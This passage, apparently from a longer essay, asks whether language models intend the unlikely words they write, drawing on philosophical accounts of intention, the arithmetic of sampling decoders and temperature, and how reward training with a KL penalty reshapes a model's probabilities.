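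In Dennett's example, a woman tells her husband on the telephone that he may bring his boss to dinner and asks him to pick up a bottle of wine. Anyone who overhears her can predict that within about an hour a car will stop outside and two people will get out, one of them holding a bottle. A Martian who calculated the path of every particle in the town could make the same prediction, but would be amazed that the human had made it with so little information. Dennett said the human has picked up a real pattern in the behaviour. On his view, if attributing beliefs and aims to a system predicts its behaviour reliably and in detail, then the system has them, and there is no further question about whether it really does.

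Critics have long complained that this view attributes intentions to too many things. It would let us say that a thermostat turns on the heating because it wants the room at twenty degrees. Dennett accepted that a thermostat has beliefs and wants in a very minimal sense, and said that richer behaviour brings richer ones. In 1981 Ned Block described a harder case, a machine that stores a sensible reply to every possible conversation of a given length and looks up the next one. It would seem from the outside to have any number of aims, even though it contained only a list. Dennett's defenders can reply that no such list would fit in the universe, so nothing people will meet works this way. That is a good practical answer, but anyone who gives it concedes that behaviour matters partly because of what it reveals about how a system works inside.

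Dennett's method gives a less clear answer for language models than its simplicity suggests. "It is trying to end on an image of injury" and "it continues text the way such texts usually continue" may predict the same next line equally well. Their predictions differ when something blocks the usual continuation. If a user forbids the word "wound" and the model evokes the same image in other words, the first description predicts the result better.

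### Is intending a kind of prediction?

Other philosophers hold that intending to do something is, at least in part, believing that one will do it. In *Decision, Intention and Certainty*, Hampshire and Hart (1958) argued that when people decide what to do, they become certain of what they will do, so a person who is still wondering whether she will go has not yet decided. In their view, this certainty rests on reasons for acting instead of on evidence.

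Paul Grice, whose account of communicative intention came up in connection with the parrot argument, defended the link between intention and belief in 1971. He imagined a man who says he intends to go to a concert on Tuesday, then adds that he may not be there because the police want to question him that afternoon and he could be in prison by the evening. His listener objects that he should have said "if I am not in prison". Grice agreed with the listener, because someone who intends to do something, strictly speaking, does not doubt that he will do it. But Grice thought that intention involves more than this belief. People first will the action, then infer from this and from what they know of their abilities that they will perform it. He called believing it without such a basis "licensed wishful thinking".

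Velleman went further in 1989. He began with a man walking up Fifth Avenue who suddenly forgets what he is doing there and stops until he remembers. Velleman inferred that people want to understand what they are doing, and so are inclined to do what they already expect of themselves. On his account, an intention is an expectation that helps to make itself true, arises from a wish for it to come true, and represents itself as such an expectation. Kieran Setiya, another defender of the view, describes an intention as a belief about what one is doing or will do that has the power to guide and motivate the action. He weakened the belief requirement to handle cases such as the carbon copies. In the version quoted in *The Desire-Belief Account of Intention Explains Everything* (Sinhababu, 2013), the agent need only be more confident of doing the thing than he would otherwise be, or do it by doing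 other things about which he is more confident in this way.

If some version of this view is right, a model could intend its next word because it predicts that word. When a model writes, its prediction helps to make itself true, as expectations do in Velleman's account. If the model gives "wound" a higher probability, "wound" is more likely to be the next word.

Bratman has been the view's main opponent. He pointed out that people can intend what they do not expect. Someone may intend to stop at a bookshop on the way home while knowing that, once on a bicycle, he tends to ride straight past. Schwenkler's *Intention as Belief* adds the reverse case, in which a person believes she will skip the bookshop without intending to. Against Velleman, Bratman raised the "problem of promiscuity". If people tend to do what they expect of themselves, then someone who expects to trip over a step should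 feel moved to trip over it. Nobody does, so something else must distinguish intentions from other expectations. Bratman (2009) also objects, in *Cognitivism about Practical Reason*, that people try to find out how the world is in theoretical reasoning and try to change it in practical reasoning. Davidson had made a similar point with a sailor who sees a squall coming. The sailor's reason for taking in sail is that it would be a shame to capsize, which is not evidence that he will take in sail.

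These objections are strong against the claim that an intention is just a belief, but weaker against the claim that the two normally go together. Holton (2009), in *Velleman on Intention*, raises a problem for Bratman's side: if intending does not bring an expectation with it, it is unclear how people coordinate around their plans, or why inconsistent plans are irrational. Clark, in *Intentions, Intending, and Belief*, takes the middle position that anyone who intends to do something also believes that she will, though the belief is not part of the intention. But the original argument from speech is not decisive. Levy (2018), in *Why Cognitivism?*, observes that "I am going to pass" can express an unprepared student's hope, and "I am going to be prime minister" a five-year-old's wish. Even when a listener does come to expect the action, the speaker may have only suggested that it will happen,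 and the belief may not be part of the intention.

The objections matter more for language models than for people, because prediction is the only thing everyone agrees the models do. Promiscuity is a concrete problem here. A base model given a page full of spelling mistakes will predict more of them and then write them. If a prediction that makes itself true were enough for an intention, the model would intend every misspelling, just as it would intend "wound". It is also unclear whether a next-token distribution is about what the model itself will do, since in training the same computation predicts words that other people wrote. The belief view requires a belief about one's own action, so a defender would need evidence that the network treats text it is writing differently from text it is only reading.

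The belief view may also pose a problem for those who see choice in unlikely words. Suppose the model gives "wound" a probability of 0.10 and the word happens to be drawn. If the distribution is the model's belief about what it will write, then the model believed just beforehand that the odds were nine to one against "wound". On the belief view, this makes "wound" a poor candidate for an intended word, much worse than a top choice at 0.97. Setiya's weaker condition helps only where something had raised the word's probability, as the request for a surgeon's voice raised it to 0.60 in the earlier example.

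### Why surprise is a poor guide

None of these accounts includes a condition on how likely the action was, so an action can be fully intentional and have a surprisal close to zero. A man who has ordered black coffee from the same counter every morning for ten years still orders it intentionally the next morning, even though the barista could have predicted it. He wants coffee, he knows how to get it, and if the machine were broken he would try the café next door.

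What a person does can be surprising without being intentional. A sneeze during a concert may startle everyone in the hall, including the person who sneezes. Anscombe's example of an involuntary movement is the jerk that sometimes runs through the body as a person falls asleep. Dice are a clearer example because their probabilities are known. Rolling two sixes has a probability of one in thirty-six, or a surprisal of 3.58 nats. Someone who rolls them intended to roll the dice but did not intend the sixes, however much she hoped for them, because nothing she did was a means of getting sixes instead of some other result. If she had loaded the dice to land on sixes, the result would have been intentional and much less surprising to anyone who knew.

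As with loaded dice, how surprising an event is depends on what the observer knows, and knowing someone's intentions usually makes their actions less surprising. In Dennett's story, the boss's arrival is predictable because the husband intends to bring him. A reader who knew that a poet had planned from the first line to end on "wound" would give that word a probability near one, while a reader who didn't know might give it 0.10. The word's surprisal would be nearly zero for the first reader and 2.30 nats for the second. If anything, then, an intention tends to make the outcome more predictable to those who know the goal, even when there are many ways of reaching it. An unlikely word by itself doesn't prove whether there was an intention behind it.

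### Five tests

The accounts disagree about which features make something an intention, but each describes something researchers could look for in a network. The tests below apply to a state that might be an intention, such as a representation of a later word.

1. The state helps to cause the output. If researchers remove or alter it, the words should change. To exclude cases like the climber's, the change should also make sense in the light of what the state represents.
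2. The state exists before the output. Every next-token distribution exists before its token, so for the next word this is trivially true. The test has some force only when the state concerns a word or an effect further ahead, like the "c" in Davidson's "action".
3. Means are fitted to it. The words on the way should be ones that make the goal easier to reach, and they should be different if the goal is different.
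4. The state persists, or the system corrects course, when something disturbs the text. If an outside hand inserts an awkward word, the following words should work their way back towards the goal.
5. The system can report the state without inferring it from its own output. A person who reads a finished stanza can guess what its author was aiming at. A report counts here only if it draws on the state itself.

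No single account asks for all five.

| Test | Anscombe | Davidson | Bratman | Dennett | Belief view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helps cause the output | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, for Velleman and Setiya |
| Exists before the output | No | For actions that take time | Yes, for plans | No | For future actions |
| Means fitted to it | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, as a pattern in behaviour | Yes |
| Persists or corrects course | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, as a pattern in behaviour | No |
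| Reported without inference from output | Yes, for people | No | No | No | Yes |

Anscombe's entry for correcting course is "yes" because her shopper has to change the basket when it does not match the list. Davidson's own definition does not mention correction, but the most promising repair for deviant causal chains does. Defenders of the belief view include fitting means to ends because it is inconsistent to believe that you will reach an end, and that only one route leads there, without believing that you will take that route. They also require a belief about one's own action that does not come from watching oneself. They do not strictly require a spoken report of that belief, but in a system that can talk, a report is the natural way to find out whether it has one.

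The tests are much more informative together than separately. A thermostat's setting helps cause the heating to come on, exists beforehand, and brings the room back to twenty degrees after someone opens a window. But the thermostat fails the test on means, because it can do only one thing and does it whether or not the boiler is working. A system that passed the first four tests and failed the fifth would be roughly like Anscombe's cat, with an aim that guides what it does but no knowledge of that aim to express. A model that passed only the fifth would describe its plans fluently, but its descriptions would not report any real intention, because no state behind them would affect what it wrote.

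## When sampling picks an unlikely word, did the model choose it?

A decoder is the program that picks a word using the network's probabilities. If "wound" turns up in a line about the moon, the network gave it a probability of 0.10 and the decoder picked it. We can work out the decoder's contribution exactly, because it uses only a little arithmetic and a random number.

### How a decoder picks a word

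The simplest rule is greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token. After "The moon hung like a", a greedy decoder writes "lantern" every time. A sampling decoder gives each token a range as wide as its probability, draws a random number between 0 and 1, and writes the token whose range contains that number. Here "lantern" covers 0 to 0.40, "coin" 0.40 to 0.70, "pearl" 0.70 to 0.90 and "wound" 0.90 to 1. A draw of 0.55 gives "coin", and a draw of 0.93 gives "wound".

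Temperature changes the lengths of these stretches before the draw. The decoder divides every score by the temperature, T, and then applies softmax as usual. This has the same effect as raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling:

new probability = p^(1/T) ÷ sum of p^(1/T) over all tokens

At T = 0.5 the power is 2. The four probabilities become 0.16, 0.09, 0.04 and 0.01, which add up to 0.30, so the probability of "wound" is 0.01 ÷ 0.30, or 0.033. At T = 2 the power is one half, so the probabilities become their square roots, which add up to 1.944, and the probability of "wound" is 0.316 ÷ 1.944, or 0.163.

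| Token | T = 0 | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| lantern | 1 | 0.533 | 0.40 | 0.325 |
| coin | 0 | 0.300 | 0.30 | 0.282 |
| pearl | 0 | 0.133 | 0.20 | 0.230 |
| wound | 0 | 0.033 | 0.10 | 0.163 |

The formula is undefined at T = 0 because it divides by T, so by convention that setting means greedy decoding. Temperature never changes the tokens' ranking by probability, but with the same network and the same scores, "wound" is almost five times as likely at T = 2 as at T = 0.5.

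A real vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens, and most of them would make no sense in a given place. Each of these has a tiny probability, but together they add up, so a decoder that samples from the full list will sooner or later write nonsense. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) blamed this "unreliable tail" for much bad machine text and proposed nucleus sampling, now usually called top-p, as a remedy. The decoder ranks the tokens from most to least likely, keeps the smallest group from the top whose probabilities add up to at least p, rescales those probabilities and samples from the group. With p = 0.9, "lantern", "coin" and "pearl" together reach 0.90, so the decoder discards "wound". If the operator first raises the temperature to 2, the same three reach only 0.837, and "wound" stays in. In *Closing the Curious Case of Neural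 Text Degeneration*, Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023) gave a theoretical reason why cut-offs work. They proved that, although a network's probabilities are only estimates, discarding tokens below some threshold can guarantee that every remaining token really could come next.

Min-p, a more recent rule described in *Turning Up the Heat* (Nguyen, Baker and colleagues, 2024), multiplies the top choice's probability by a fixed base, usually between 0.05 and 0.1, and discards every token below the result. With a base of 0.1, the cut-off in the moon example is 0.04, and all four words survive. The rule is stricter when the top choice is more probable. In one of the paper's examples, a sentence about rainbows stops after "dispersion of", and the next word "light" has a probability of 98.3% at T = 1 but only 34.4% at T = 3. At T = 3, top-p still allows "water", while min-p leaves only "light"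 and "sunlight". The paper reported that min-p produced better and more varied text at high temperatures, but *Min-p, Max Exaggeration* (2025) reanalysed its data and found min-p largely indistinguishable from other methods. Whichever rule is used, an operator can make "wound" possible or impossible by changing one number, without altering the network.

### Departures that need no chooser

Suppose the top choice has a probability of 0.4 at each of 20 steps. The chance that a sampling decoder takes it every time is 0.4^20, or about one in 90 million. On average, 12 of the 20 tokens will be something else. Even if the top choice has a probability of 0.9 at every step, only about one passage in eight will consist entirely of top choices. Random sampling therefore almost guarantees that a model's poem will contain words other than its top choices. A long passage with no such words would be unusual,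 and the likely explanation would be that the temperature was set to 0.

This weakens the argument's opening premise, that a system that only predicted text would write the most likely word. The premise would have another problem even without sampling, because the most likely next word may not begin the most likely phrase. Suppose the text so far is "They flew to" and the network gives "Paris" a probability of 0.6 and "New" 0.4. After "Paris", the sentence could continue in many ways, and the most likely next word, "for", has a probability of only 0.3. After "New", the word "York" has a probability of 0.9, so "New York" (0.36) is more likely than "Paris for" (0.18).

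- "Paris for": 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18
- "New York": 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36

Greedy decoding takes the most likely word at each step, so it writes "Paris for" even though "New York" is twice as likely as a two-word continuation. Finding the likelier continuation requires looking past the next word, which beam search does by extending several candidates at once and keeping those with the highest total probability. A system that aimed only for the most likely sentence would therefore write "New", even though "Paris" is the more likely next word. The premise leaves open whether a pure predictor should produce the most likely word or the most likely text.

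### Why people don't write the likeliest text either

Around 2019 many researchers assumed that better text would be more probable text, and that the trouble lay in finding it. Holtzman and colleagues tested this with GPT-2 by generating 5,000 passages with each of several decoders and scoring them, along with human text, by the model's own probabilities. They reported perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the average surprisal. Converted back into surprisal, some of their results look like this:

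| Text | Average surprisal per token (nats) | Passages stuck in a loop |
|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 2.52 | 0.28% |
| Greedy decoding | 0.41 | 73.66% |
| Sampling from the full list | 3.12 | 0.22% |
| Top-p with p = 0.95 | 2.57 | 0.36% |

Greedy text was far more probable than human text but mostly unreadable, since nearly three quarters of the passages ended by repeating a phrase over and over. GPT-2 gave a phrase a higher probability each time it recurred, so once a loop had started, the top choice was to continue it. Sampling from the full list had the opposite problem of picking too many improbable words. One passage meant to be about stranded whales mentions a migration of "umidauda", apparently a kind of bird. The word came from the unreliable tail of the distribution, though in a poem a reader might have taken it for a bold coinage.

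Human writing falls between these extremes, and Holtzman and colleagues suggest that this is built into language. They cite Grice, who observed that speakers avoid stating the obvious. If every word were the most predictable one, the listener would learn very little.

*Locally Typical Sampling* (Meister, Pimentel and colleagues, 2022) gives a more mathematical account, which begins with a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. The single most likely sequence of 100 flips is 100 heads, but nobody would expect to see it. Any particular sequence with 60 heads and 40 tails is about 11 million times less likely, but there are more than 10^28 of those and only one with 100 heads. Almost every sequence that occurs has an average surprisal close to the coin's entropy, and information theorists call such sequences typical. The most likely text is similarly atypical of what people write. In some machine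 translation experiments that the paper mentions, the most probable translation of a sentence was usually empty.

They then proposed that text seems natural when each word's surprisal is close to the entropy at that point, and built a decoder that ranks tokens by the gap between the two. It keeps the closest tokens until their probabilities reach a set total. In the moon example, the entropy is 1.28 nats, and the surprisals, from closest to farthest, are 1.20 for "coin", 1.61 for "pearl", 0.92 for "lantern" and 2.30 for "wound". With a total of 0.5, the decoder keeps only "coin" and "pearl". This arithmetic alone rules out "lantern", the most likely word, though a reader who noticed the omission might well credit the decoder with taste.

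Grice's explanation gives some support to the view that models choose their unlikely words, but the words alone can't settle the question. If people depart from the most likely words because they want to tell their listeners something, then those departures in human text are signs of intention. A network trained to predict that text reproduces the departures too, and they would look the same whether or not it had also acquired any of the intention behind them.

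### What temperature does to creativity

If the random draw were the source of a model's creativity, more randomness should produce more creative text. Temperature controls how random the draw is, and people often call it the "creativity parameter" for this reason. Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2024) tested this idea in *Is Temperature the Creativity Parameter of Large Language Models?*, using Llama 2-Chat, a post-trained model from Meta, and the prompt "Write a story." They generated stories at seven temperatures from almost 0 to 2, and 36 people rated 31 of them. The raters compared each story for novelty and typicality with the greedy one, which was generated by always picking the most likely token. They also judged how well each story held together and how easy it was to follow.

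Novelty rose by only about 0.3 points on a five-point scale for each one-unit increase in temperature, and the stories became slightly harder to follow. Temperature had no detectable link with typicality or with how well the sentences connected. The study was small and used one prompt and an old model. It also sampled only from the 50 most likely tokens at each step, which must have kept the stories readable at the highest temperatures.

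*Before and After Temperature*, by Parupudi, Ponnada and colleagues (2026), shows what happens without that protection. They gave 500 creative prompts, such as story openings and requests for unusual uses of an object, to the small post-trained model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at temperatures of 0.3, 0.8 and 1.5, and measured how many of the most likely tokens together held 95% of the probability. The number grew from about 1 to about 131 at the highest temperature, where the text became incoherent. The figure of 131 is too low, because they counted only within the 200 highest-scoring tokens, and at that temperature the decoder drew a token from outside those 200 in 88% of cases.

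Two language models ranked three answers to every prompt for creativity, sampled at T = 0.3, 0.8 and 1.5, and between them they put the answer at T = 1.5 last in 999 of 1,000 rankings. Three of the researchers, who did not know which temperature was which, agreed on a subset of 150 prompts. This is unsurprising, since all the raters had instructions to penalise incoherence. The language models ranked answers at 0.8 above those at 0.3 by a moderate margin, but the human raters barely distinguished them. At T = 0.3 this model's perplexity was 1.19, an average surprisal of 0.17 nats, so the text consisted almost entirely of its top choices. People still found that text about as creative as text with far more departures, so little of what they liked in it can have come from random sampling.

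Creativity ratings depend on taste, but software can check whether a proposed molecule is chemically possible. In *How Creative Are Large Language Models in Generating Molecules?*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3 8B propose molecules that would be easy to synthesise, at temperatures from 0.25 to 1.5, and used software to check whether each one was possible and met the requirement. The molecules became more diverse as the temperature rose. The share that passed the checks held steady or improved a little up to about 1.0, then fell. Moderate randomness widened the search without lowering that share, but it was the network that kept the proposals chemically possible.

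*Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks*, by Tan, Choy and colleagues (2026), separates the range of ideas a model produces from what psychologists call convergent creativity, which is how well the finished answer does the job. To measure range, they sampled ten possible next steps at each point, grouped them by meaning and calculated the entropy of the groups. Range increased with temperature, but convergent creativity showed no discernible link with it. That lack of a link is weaker evidence than it seems, because their procedure always added the most probable of the ten steps to the answer, which removes much of the randomness before anyone judges the result.

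Randomly chosen words score very well on a test that rewards only difference. One popular test asks for ten nouns as unlike one another as possible and scores the distances between their meanings. In *Beyond Divergent Creativity*, Nakajima, Zuiderveld and Pezzelle (2026) entered nouns drawn at random from a dictionary, and no family of language models outscored them at any temperature. Raising the temperature improved some families' scores and lowered others'.

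These results count against a crude version of the statistical reading, which attributes creativity to chance. Chance adds variety, but it doesn't make an unlikely word a good one, and past a certain point more randomness makes good ones rarer. The more careful version attributes the aptness of "wound" to the training text and uses the random draw only to explain why that word appeared on this occasion.

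### Running it again

Anyone who can change a model's settings can test a suspicious word. Computers produce random numbers with a formula that starts from a number called the seed, which determines the draws. The tester can generate the text again with many different seeds, keeping the prompt and other settings fixed, and count how often the word turns up. The last step is to generate the text once more at temperature 0.

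If "wound" appears in about a tenth of the runs and "lantern" appears at temperature 0, the random draw explains why "wound" was picked. If "wound" still appears at temperature 0, the explanation must lie in the network's scores. This would happen with the request for a battlefield surgeon's voice, which made "wound" the top choice with a probability of 0.60.

A handful of runs is too few. A word with a probability of 0.10 has a 12% chance of not appearing in 20 runs, and it takes 44 runs to be 99% sure of seeing it at least once. To test the single word, the new runs should all start from "The moon hung like a", because runs that start earlier soon diverge and may never mention the moon. To test whether the poem as a whole tends towards images of injury, the runs should start from the prompt, and the count should include "scar" and "gash".

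A very low temperature has nearly the same effect as a temperature of 0. At T = 0.001, the lowest setting in the story experiment, the power in the formula is 1,000, so a token 1% less likely than the top choice is picked about once for every 23,000 times the top choice is. Peeperkorn and colleagues got only one story besides the greedy one at that setting, presumably because two tokens were almost exactly tied somewhere.

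Some unusual words pass the check easily. Schapiro, Gladstone and colleagues (2026), in *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?*, gave the ten-noun test to 55 post-trained models, 40 times at each temperature. GPT-5.4 included "quasar" in 39 of 40 answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 included "justice" in all 40, even at a temperature of 2. Someone who saw all 40 lists would probably call "quasar" a habit, though it might seem inspired in a single list. Passing the check rules out a lucky draw but leaves other explanations, including a stock answer learned in training, an instruction in the prompt and a plan.

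One line can contain a word picked by chance and others that come from the network's response to it. Suppose sampling happens to pick "wound" and the poem continues with "stitched". Given "wound", "stitched" may be the most likely next word, in which case the model would still produce it if the temperature were 0 from that point on. Similarly, a poet who opens a dictionary at random for a first word did not choose that word over its neighbours, but may deliberately build the rest of the stanza around it. So when a word fails the temperature 0 check, we can't conclude anything about whether the words after it serve an aim.

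The full check isn't possible for some models. *Expressing Social Emotions* (2026) reports that one OpenAI reasoning model accepted only its default temperature, and *Heaven-Sent or Hell-Bent?* (2025) left the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 out of its temperature comparison because it had no such setting. These models can still be run repeatedly, but the results need careful interpretation because the decoder also samples the reasoning that the models write before answering. If a draw puts "wound" into the reasoning, the word may be almost certain by the time the answer begins, and rerunning only the answer would miss that earlier draw.

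### The reply that the model shaped the options

Those who say the model chose the word can accept all this and answer that the draw only picked from the probabilities the network had set. If all 50,000 tokens in a vocabulary were equally likely, "wound" would have a one in 50,000 chance of being drawn. The network raised that chance to one in ten and left "Tuesday" and "of" with almost none. It takes 10.8 nats of information to single out one token from 50,000 equally likely ones. The network's probabilities account for 8.5 of those nats, and the draw accounts for the other 2.3.

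The model computes the probabilities, and a separate sampling step draws the word. *From Model Choice to Model Belief* (2025) applies this division to market research, calling the probabilities "model belief" and the drawn answer "model choice". Over 1,000 runs of a question about buying Pampers nappies, the two gave nearly the same average at temperature 1, but the drawn answers were much more scattered. Each draw is noisy evidence of the distribution behind it, so the distribution is the better place to look for an aim. The distribution can also change a great deal when the temperature stays the same. *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) found that having models think in a mixture of languages at temperature 1 gave about as much variety as having them think in English at temperature 2.

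But the reply undermines the argument it was meant to defend. The network shaped the probabilities of both words, and it made "lantern" four times as likely as "wound". If shaping the options amounts to choosing, the model chose the obvious word at least as much as the surprising one, so its departures from the top choice are no longer special evidence of intention.

It also matters how the network came to give "wound" a probability of 0.10. Someone who can't decide where to eat might draw one of four restaurant names from a hat. She chose the four because she wanted a good dinner and believed each would provide one, though she didn't choose the one she drew over the other three. The network's 0.10 could have a similar source, if something inside it represented an image of injury and raised the probability of words that suit it. It could also simply reflect how often similar passages in the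 training text continued with "wound". Resampling with new seeds can't distinguish these two cases, because "wound" would appear in about one run in ten either way.

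## Does a chatbot trained by reward still only predict text?

For a base model, the 0.10 probability that the network gives "wound" comes from text that people wrote. A chatbot's probabilities also depend on which answers developers rewarded during post-training. Some writers conclude that "next-token predictor" no longer fairly describes chatbots. Whether they are right depends on which feature of the system the term is meant to describe.

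### What "only predicts tokens" can mean

The phrase can refer to the format of a model's output, the objective of its training, or the mechanism that the network learned.

A language model writes one token at a time both before and after post-training, and it can't take back a token once it is written. People also speak one word at a time and can't take any back, so we can learn little from this constraint about what shapes the model's probabilities.

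The objective is the quantity that developers adjust the network to improve. In pretraining, it is the surprisal of the token that came next in existing text, so every prediction has a right answer. In reward training, the model writes a whole response and a person or program scores it, with no existing text for the model to match. So if "only predicts" refers to the objective, it is false of a chatbot trained by reward.

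The training objective doesn't settle what computation a network ends up performing, even for a base model. *Aren't AIs just predicting the next token?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the example of a transcript in which a student asks a physics professor a new question. To predict the professor's answer well, a network has to work out some physics. Astral Codex Ten points to predictive coding, a neuroscience theory that the brain learns by constantly predicting what it will sense next. If the theory is right, learning by prediction is compatible with having intentions, since people have them.

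| "Only predicts tokens" as a claim about | Base model | After reward training |
|---|---|---|
| Format: it writes one token at a time from a distribution | True | True |
| Objective: developers trained it only to match existing text | True | False |
| Mechanism: it contains only estimates of what usually comes next | Open | Open |

### How reward changes the probabilities

Instruction tuning, the usual first stage of post-training, is a form of supervised fine-tuning. It keeps the pretraining objective and applies it to good answers written by people or other models.

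Preference training comes next. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) describes the standard recipe. Developers first train a separate reward model to predict which of two texts a person would prefer, then adjust the language model so that its answers get high scores from the reward model. A common shortcut, direct preference optimisation, skips the reward model and adjusts the language model's probabilities using the pairs of preferred and rejected texts. When answers can be checked, a program can do the scoring, typically giving 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Learning from scores on one's own attempts is called reinforcement learning.

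Reward alone has an awkward consequence. Korbak and colleagues point out that if one text scores higher than every other, the best strategy is to write that text every time. This holds even when the reward captures exactly what people like. To prevent it, developers often subtract a penalty for moving away from the base model:

objective = average reward − β × average of ln(new probability ÷ base probability)

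Both averages are over what the trained model writes. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ. It is zero when they are identical and positive otherwise. The number β sets how much reward a departure must bring to be worthwhile.

The best possible distribution follows in a few steps. Write p for an output's base probability, q for its new probability and r for its reward. The objective is then the sum, over all outputs, of q × [r − β ln(q ÷ p)]. Since r equals β ln e^(r/β), the bracket can be rewritten as −β ln(q ÷ (p × e^(r/β))). The products p × e^(r/β) don't add up to one, so we divide each by their total, Z. The objective becomes

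β ln Z − β × (KL divergence of q from p × e^(r/β) ÷ Z)

The first term doesn't depend on q, and the divergence is smallest, at zero, when the two distributions are the same. The optimum is therefore

new probability = base probability × e^(reward/β) ÷ Z

*Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same proof for an agent that acts over many steps. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes that the formula also covers rewards from both human preferences and automatic checks, because they differ only in where r comes from.

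Suppose developers give a reward of 1 for ending the moon line with "wound" and 0 for the other three words, with β = 0.5. The multiplier for "wound" is e^2, or 7.39, which turns 0.10 into 0.739. The other words have a multiplier of 1, so they stay at 0.40, 0.30 and 0.20. The total is 1.639, so the new probability of "wound" is 0.739 ÷ 1.639, or 0.45.

| Token | Base model | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
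|---|---|---|---|---|
| lantern | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.24 | 0.0002 |
| coin | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.0001 |
| pearl | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.0001 |
| wound | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.45 | 0.9996 |
| Entropy (nats) | 1.28 | 1.36 | 1.27 | 0.004 |

At β = 0.5, the objective is 0.25 for this distribution. It would be 0.10 if the model didn't change, and −0.15 if the model always wrote "wound", because the penalty would then outweigh the reward.

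"Wound" is now the top choice. Its surprisal is 2.30 nats under the base model and 0.80 under the trained model. Asking for a surgeon's voice had a similar effect, but here the prompt doesn't have to ask. A chatbot can therefore repeatedly depart from what people usually write while closely following its own distribution.

The example treats one word as the whole output, but a chatbot normally gets its score after finishing an answer. The formula then applies to whole answers, and a word's multiplier becomes the average of e^(reward/β) over the ways the base model might continue after it. Suppose only half of the stanzas that follow "wound" earn the reward, and none of those that follow the other words do. The multiplier for "wound" is then (7.39 + 1) ÷ 2, or 4.19, and its probability rises to 0.32, still just ahead of "lantern" at 0.30. At the optimum, a word's probability therefore depends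 on how well the answers that follow it tend to score, which frequencies in existing text would not show.

Korbak and colleagues nevertheless think this training is better understood as prediction. The formula has the form of Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities given evidence. The base model supplies the starting probabilities, and the reward serves as the evidence. On this reading, the trained model predicts what the base model would have written, given that the text is the kind that scores well. So a defender of the statistical reading can still describe the result as prediction even with a reward in the objective, and the model's probabilities are the same under either description.

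But the Bayesian reading depends on the penalty, and developers don't always use one. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) observes that when the penalty's weight, β, is zero, the objective no longer refers to the base model. The reward stage of Olmo 3, a family of models whose developers published the training data and intermediate versions, had no such penalty. Without it, the base model is only the starting point for training, and it is hard to see what text the finished model would be predicting.

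### The argument from chess

Downes (2026), in *"Next-token predictor" is the wrong mental model for LLMs*, repeats an argument from a blog post Garrin McGoldrick wrote that September. McGoldrick compares two chess programs. One predicts the move a grandmaster would most likely play. The other picks the move that gives it the best chance of winning, and it learned partly from games it generated itself. Both take a position and produce a move, but McGoldrick thinks it "would be strange" to call the second a next-move predictor. Downes finds this convincing and thinks today's language models are like the second program.

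The two programs differ most clearly in how they handle mistakes. Li and Jiang (2026), in *Tracking vs. Deciding*, argue that an engine meant to play like a strong human should reproduce human errors instead of playing as well as possible. If strong players miss a winning sacrifice 95% of the time, an accurate predictor gives it a probability of 0.05. The program that plays to win should choose the sacrifice every time, however rarely people find it.

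A chatbot's training combines prediction and reward, because reward training starts from a network that has already learned to predict what people write. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, reproduced this sequence in chess. They trained small language models to predict moves in human games from the website Lichess, then taught them to write out possible continuations before moving, and finally rewarded them for solving puzzles. An attempt received a reward of 1 if every move matched the solution and 0 otherwise.

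On easy puzzles, training with reward mostly strengthened correct moves that were already likely. On harder ones, it sometimes raised a correct move from a probability below 0.05 into the top three. Lowering the temperature could not do that, because it leaves the ranking unchanged. Shen and colleagues also found that a single sharpening factor for all positions fitted the changes only moderately well. On hard puzzles, the training also made some wrong moves more likely.

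The experiment is good evidence that reward can do more than strengthen tendencies a model already has. But it is an imperfect match for McGoldrick's second program, because each puzzle had a single correct line of play, and one could still say that the models learned to predict the answer key. It would be harder to say that of a program rewarded for winning complete games. Rewarding good moves also doesn't guarantee good play. In *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?* (2025), language models rewarded for the quality of their chess moves stopped improving far below expert level, apparently because they had learned too little about the game in pretraining.

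The chess argument refutes the claim that developers train chatbots only to match existing text, but it doesn't show what a trained network does when given a chess position or half a line of verse.

### Habit or goal?

*Aren't AIs just predicting the next token?* makes the bolder claim that reward training gives a model's outputs "a quality of steering". Its example is a dirty joke whose most likely ending is a swear word. ChatGPT may be able to predict that ending but will often finish the joke differently, because its developers trained it not to swear.

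One could object that the network need not be steering toward anything. Reward training changes its weights, the stored numbers that determine its scores for possible next words, but nothing rates the answer when a user later asks for a joke. The training may have left only a habit of giving swear words low scores in most contexts. Similarly, a network could raise the score of "wound" after phrases about the moon without representing injury, the reader or the rest of the poem. The word's probability could even reflect where it tends to lead without the network predicting later text as it writes, because training on thousands of rated poems could already have raised that probability.

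The reward explains why the network gives "wound" a probability of 0.45, but it was the developers' reason for training the network that way. On Davidson's account, something like the network's own want and belief would have to cause the word.

Psychologists face the same problem with animals and people. *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-like Agents* (2026) notes that one action can come from a habit, a goal or both, which makes its source hard to infer from behaviour. The usual test is outcome devaluation. A rat learns to press a lever for food, and the experimenter then makes the food unappealing, for instance by pairing it with illness. The rat then gets the lever back, but pressing it no longer delivers food. If the rat presses much less, its behaviour depended on the food's current value, but if it presses as much as before, the pressing is a habit.

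A simple version of this test for a chatbot would use the prompt. Suppose training rewarded images of injury because raters admired them, and a user says the poem is for someone recovering from surgery who can't bear such images. A network that had only learned to write "wound" after phrases about the moon would still write it, but one guided by the reader's reaction should switch to another image without further training.

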